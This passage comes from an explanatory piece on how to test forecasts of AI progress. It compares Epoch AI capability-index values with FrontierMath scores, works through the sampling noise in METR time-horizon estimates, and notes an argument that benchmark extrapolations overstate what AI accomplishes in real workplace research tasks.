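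Such a test also includes an error that comparing ECI values leaves out. In a data set that Epoch AI published with an earlier version of the index, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECI of 146.2 and scored 10 percent on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 144.1 and scored 20 percent. A forecaster who predicted both ECI values exactly would still have missed at least one of these scores. Epoch AI warns that the bands around its predicted scores show uncertainty about the average score at a given ECI, not the range in which a single model's score will fall. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better when such differences are large.

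Converting a forecast back to benchmark scores also brings back the 100 percent cap. A forecaster should therefore name several benchmarks in advance, including some with predicted scores well below 100 percent.

The same test works for time horizons. If β is 1, a forecast horizon of 24 hours implies that the model will complete 60 percent of 16-hour tasks, and an actual horizon of 40 hours implies 71 percent. With 31 such tasks, the sampling noise is about 8 points, so the 11-point gap would be weak evidence against the forecast. METR would need several times as many long tasks to tell the two horizons apart reliably.

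One can also compare the forecast with results from outside the benchmark. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated METR horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. A forecast can be right about METR's tasks and still mispredict what AI will do at work, so forecasting that work requires outcomes from the job, such as the share of assigned tasks that people accept without rework.
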